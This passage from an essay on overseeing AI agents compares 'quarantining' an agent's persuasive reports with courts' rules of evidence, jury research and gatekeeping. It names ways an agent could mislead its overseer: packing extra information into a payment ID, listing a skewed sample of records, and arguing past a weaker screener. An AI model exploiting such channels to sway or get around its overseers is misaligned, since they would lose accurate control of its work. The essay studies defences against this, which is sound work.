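An overseer gets the same protection only if she takes the planning model's role and doesn't read the text. The engineer could have a model go through the agent's thirty pages and return only the ID numbers of load tests and of payments the agent lists as charged twice. Ordinary software would discard anything in the wrong format, look up the rest in the company's own records, and compare each test's hours with the busiest hour of the day. Without reading anything the agent wrote, she could learn that the double charges on page 22 are real and that the load test on page 9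 missed the busiest hour.

A twelve-digit payment number can carry about 40 bits, far more than a choice among eight options. The extra capacity is acceptable here because the software uses the number only to find a record. The agent could still list an unrepresentative set of payments, so she should also have the software search all payments since March for duplicates.

This works because somebody can say in advance what a right answer looks like and where to check it. But no record or theorem settles whether to replace the service. The engineer has to weigh the cost of a new system against undoing one update, and guess how well her team could maintain the new system and how customers would react to a difficult changeover.

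The engineer could pick out the parts that software can check, but that also takes judgment. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue, a piece of code that holds tasks until a program is ready for them. Before anyone can prove that a queue works, someone has to decide whether "works" means keeping tasks in order, never corrupting memory or never getting stuck, and which failures to allow for. The agent knows the payment code better than she does, so she may want its advice on what to prove. If it gives reasons for its advice, she will be reading its arguments again.

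## How courts keep material from juries

When software can't check an answer, somebody has to weigh the arguments. Courts do this, and they limit what the people who decide can hear. In the United States, people may say almost anything to sway voters, but those trying to sway a court must follow rules of evidence, professional codes and sometimes gag orders. Peters (2004) points out in *Adjudicative Speech and the First Amendment* that court decisions can matter as much as political ones, so the stakes alone don't explain the difference.

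### Weighing usefulness against danger

Under Rule 402 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, jurors may hear any relevant evidence unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule forbids it. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if certain dangers "substantially" outweigh its *probative value*, meaning how much it helps to prove something. The dangers include unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury and wasting time.

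Evidence is unfairly prejudicial when jurors can't weigh it rationally, not just because it damages one side. *Rule 403 "Balancing"*, a section of a legal treatise on vLex, notes that if damage were enough, a confession would be among the first evidence excluded. An overseer who refused to read an argument merely because it might convince her would ignore this distinction.

Suppose a customer sues the engineer's company over a double charge, and she can recover the money only if she reported it within 60 days. The phone log shows that she called on day 58, but the company says she called about something else. Her lawyer wants to play a recording in which she reports the double charge and then sobs for four minutes about losing her flat. The judge could reason as follows:

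1. The recording is relevant, because it shows what the call was about.
2. It adds little if the call-centre worker wrote "customer reports double charge" at the time.
3. It could lead jurors to decide out of pity, although her distress has no bearing on whether she called in time.
4. The judge could play only the first sentence, or tell jurors to use the recording only to decide what the call was about.
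5. With the written note available, the danger probably outweighs the value substantially, so the judge excludes the recording. Without the note, the recording is the only proof, and the judge admits at least the first sentence.

The second and fourth steps follow the official notes to the rule, reproduced in Justia's *2013 US Code*. Under those notes, judges should consider what other proof is available and whether an instruction to the jury would work.

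The word "substantially" in Rule 403 favours letting evidence in. Judges don't put numbers on this, but suppose a piece of evidence would correct four verdicts in 100 and spoil five. A judge who cared only about accuracy would exclude it, but a judge applying Rule 403 would probably admit it. If it spoiled 20, the rule would allow the judge to exclude it. Quarantine starts from the opposite presumption, since the overseer reads nothing unless there is a reason for an exception.

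### One-sided contact, and who reads first

The American Bar Association's Model Code of Judicial Conduct also limits what reaches the judge. It forbids judges to discuss a pending case with one side while the other is absent, with a few exceptions such as scheduling. If one side sends the judge a message about the case anyway, the judge must tell the other side what it said and let them respond. By this standard, nearly everything the engineer reads from her agent is improper contact, because nobody on the other side sees it or replies.

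The ban does not prevent influence unrelated to the case. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) recall that Justice Antonin Scalia refused to withdraw from a Supreme Court case involving Vice President Dick Cheney, although the two had gone duck hunting together three weeks after the court agreed to hear it. An engineer who works with the same agent every day may likewise come to trust it for reasons unrelated to the plan in front of her.

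In a jury trial, the judge has to examine disputed evidence, normally out of the jury's hearing, before deciding whether jurors may see it. The jurors then decide the facts without seeing what the judge excluded. When there is no jury, the judge also decides the facts and has to disregard any evidence she excluded.

### Asking jurors to disregard evidence

Jurors sometimes hear forbidden evidence anyway, for instance when a witness blurts it out. The judge then tells them to disregard it. If people could do this reliably, the engineer would have much less need for quarantine, because she could read all thirty pages and then disregard whatever turned out to be misleading.

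Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not fully remove the effect. They described the remaining effect as small but "quite robust". For evidence against the defendant, the instruction worked better when the judge gave a reason such as unreliability than when the judge gave no reason or said the evidence had been obtained illegally.

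Wistrich and colleagues describe an experiment by Kassin and Sommers that shows how much the reason for excluding evidence can matter. Students read about a murder case with weak evidence, and some also learned of a wiretapped phone call in which the defendant incriminated himself.

| What the students learned about the phone call | Found the defendant guilty |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% |
| The judge allowed it | 79% |
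| The judge told them to disregard it because the police had no warrant | 55% |
| The judge told them to disregard it because the tape was inaudible | 24% |

The missing warrant gave the students no reason to doubt what the defendant had said, and the instruction removed less than half of the call's effect. The inaudible tape did give them a reason to doubt it, and the effect disappeared. Knowing that a persuasive AI wrote a document is more like knowing about the missing warrant, because it doesn't show the engineer which claims are wrong. This may be why the wardens in the earlier simulations did better when they explained their warnings. But the evidence on whether giving reasons helps is mixed. Another experiment that Wistrich and colleagues cite found that a legal explanation made matters worse.

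Even a good reason to disregard information may not remove its effect. In another study they describe, students who had heard nothing bad about a teaching assistant rated her niceness at 9.33 out of 10 on average. Students who had heard a bad story about her gave 6.58, and those who then learned that the story was about somebody else gave 8.09. The correction restored only a little over half of the loss.

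Instructions to disregard evidence can also backfire. In an early experiment with 30 mock juries, the average award to an injured passenger was $33,000 when the driver had no insurance and $37,000 when he was insured. When the judge told jurors to disregard the insurance, the average rose to $46,000. With so few juries, the increase could easily be due to chance. Later studies have found results ranging from a similar backlash to full compliance.

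In *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, Sklansky (2013) argues that lawyers and psychologists have become too pessimistic about whether jurors follow instructions on evidence. He reviewed 33 published studies and found that many were designed in ways that made the instructions look less effective. Some had no group that saw the evidence without an instruction, so they could show that the evidence still influenced jurors but not how much the instruction had reduced that influence. In one study, the judge told jurors to use a defendant's earlier conviction only to help determine who had committed the robbery. The law tries to prevent exactly that inference, so jurors could obey the instruction and still be prejudiced. Most studies also left out deliberation, although jurors who deliberate seem to follow instructions better and remind one another to leave the evidence aside.

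The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes Steblay and colleagues' conclusion that instructions don't effectively eliminate the use of inadmissible evidence. Sklansky replies that nobody should expect them to eliminate it, and reads the same results as showing that instructions work imperfectly. He seems right, but a small remaining effect from one piece of evidence is limited reassurance for someone who has read thirty pages of persuasive content. The analysts in the farming study, for example, would struggle to work out what they would have concluded without their agent's advice on method.

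Sklansky also distinguishes disregarding evidence from forgetting it. In one experiment he cites, jurors who had been told to disregard evidence changed their verdicts after deliberating but kept their private beliefs. If the only support for a plan is a claim that an overseer has agreed not to count, she might likewise reject the plan even though she still finds it convincing.

### Judges do little better

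Judges have legal training and usually understand why a rule excludes evidence. To test whether this helps them ignore such evidence, Wistrich and colleagues gave hypothetical cases to 265 judges at five conferences. For each case, some judges saw only the admissible evidence, and others also saw material they were supposed to ignore. In most of the cases, the second group ruled on whether the material was admissible. The last column gives the results for judges who excluded it or had to disregard it.

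| Case and inadmissible information | Without the information | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract dispute: the plaintiff's private admission to his lawyer | 55.6% found for him | 29.2% |
| Sexual assault: the complainant's sexual history | 49.1% convicted | 20.0% |
| Lost arm: a settlement demand of $175,000 | $1,396,000 average award | $612,000 |
| Lost arm: a settlement demand of $10 million | $808,000 average award | $2,210,000 |
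| Drug sentence: facts the prosecution had promised not to use | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| Robbery: a confession obtained after the suspect asked for a lawyer | 17.7% convicted | 20.7% |

The difference in the robbery case could be due to chance. The judges also seemed able to ignore what a police search had found when deciding whether the police had good grounds to search. Both samples would probably have revealed a 30-point effect but could easily have missed a 10-point one. In a seventh case, a plaintiff's old fraud conviction seemed to lower awards slightly, but that difference could also be due to chance.

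Wistrich and colleagues tentatively suggest that judges were better at ignoring inadmissible information when a higher court was likely to review the decision. If that is right, a company could help its overseers by having someone re-examine a sample of their approvals. But this explanation comes from comparing seven very different cases, and the judges knew their answers would not affect a real defendant.

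These results show that judges were influenced, but not that they reached worse conclusions. In the contract dispute, the plaintiff had privately admitted that he never asked for the film credit he was suing over. Judges who couldn't ignore this probably had a more accurate view of what had happened. The law keeps conversations with lawyers private so that people can speak freely, even if this makes rulings less accurate. An overseer has no such reason to ignore true and decisive information, but the experiments suggest that she would also struggle to ignore a misleading number, since the settlement demands in the table shifted awards by a factor of more than two.

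Professional training may protect people in narrower tasks. In an experiment described in Temple Law School's *Faculty Scholarship*, cultural values affected how members of the public interpreted statutes but not how judges or lawyers did. Lawyers train to interpret statutes, but few engineers have comparable practice at resisting an AI's arguments.

Wistrich and colleagues recommend dividing the work between two judges. One could handle settlement talks and disputes over documents while the other decides the case, and they could swap roles in the next one. The second judge would have to spend time learning the case. The engineer and a colleague could do the same with their agents' plans, as long as the one who reads the argument passes on only records to check, not an opinion.

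### Is it right to withhold evidence?

In *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that judges can be justified in keeping relevant evidence from jurors if this makes the jurors more likely to reach the truth. Judges withhold such evidence whenever they exclude hearsay, past crimes or testimony about a defendant's character. Goldman uses the rules of evidence to challenge the natural principle that anyone who controls the evidence should give a decision-maker everything relevant that takes almost no effort or expense to supply.

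Whether excluding evidence makes verdicts more accurate depends on the jurors. In *The Effect of Evidentiary Rules on Conviction Rates*, Lundberg and Mungan (2020) mathematically model rules that stop jurors from drawing conclusions from a defendant's characteristics. If jurors reason correctly, no such rule can convict both fewer innocent people and more guilty ones, and under plausible conditions such a rule convicts more innocent people and fewer guilty ones. This fits Good's proof that free evidence never hurts a rational agent. If jurors are biased enough, though, exclusion can make verdicts more accurate.

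One objection is that gatekeepers also make mistakes. Wistrich and colleagues gave 36 judges the same facts and asked whether they would allow the plaintiff's private admission as evidence. Twelve said yes and 24 said no, so what a decision-maker sees can depend on who screens it. Higher courts correct few of these rulings. Wistrich and colleagues cite a count from 1990 in which appeals overturned only 30 verdicts for errors about evidence, 14 of them for wrongful exclusions. Federal district courts held about 20,000 trials a year at the time. Most rulings may have been sound or harmless, but a gatekeeper whom nobody checks could decide cases by choosing what others see.

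The other objection is that people who must decide have a right to judge the evidence for themselves. *Science communication paternalism and spillovers* (2025) describes epistemic paternalism as interfering with someone's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good. Jurors don't consent to having a defendant's past kept from them, but the engineer could choose her own filter, which would largely remove the objection. It would be stronger if her employer imposed the filter and still held her responsible for what she approved. Even then, other people's interests matter too. Courts exclude evidence partly to protect defendants, and the company's customers have a similar interest in her not being misled.

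### What a court has that an overseer lacks

Courts offer a precedent for deciding in advance what kinds of material to keep out, and for having one person screen the material and another make the decision. They offer much less support for refusing to read an AI's arguments at all, because a judge removes only particular items and the jurors then hear each side's lawyers argue at length about the rest.

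The arrangement also relies on a gatekeeper who is about as able as the advocates. Most judges have been lawyers and can recognise the tactics lawyers use. A person or weaker model screening the work of a more capable AI may not see why a passage is misleading. Rules that exclude whole categories of material are easier for a weaker gatekeeper to apply. A judge can exclude a second-hand report without working out whether it is true, and a company could refuse any test result that doesn't come with a log from its own systems.

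Finally, a judge rarely has to find the flaws in evidence alone. The opposing lawyer studies the evidence, objects to it and explains what is wrong with it. If the judge still admits it, that lawyer can question the witness and present evidence for the other side. If the engineer's agent were a witness, the opposing lawyer would ask which hours the load test had covered. But the agent has no such opponent unless the company sets one up, as in a debate between AIs.
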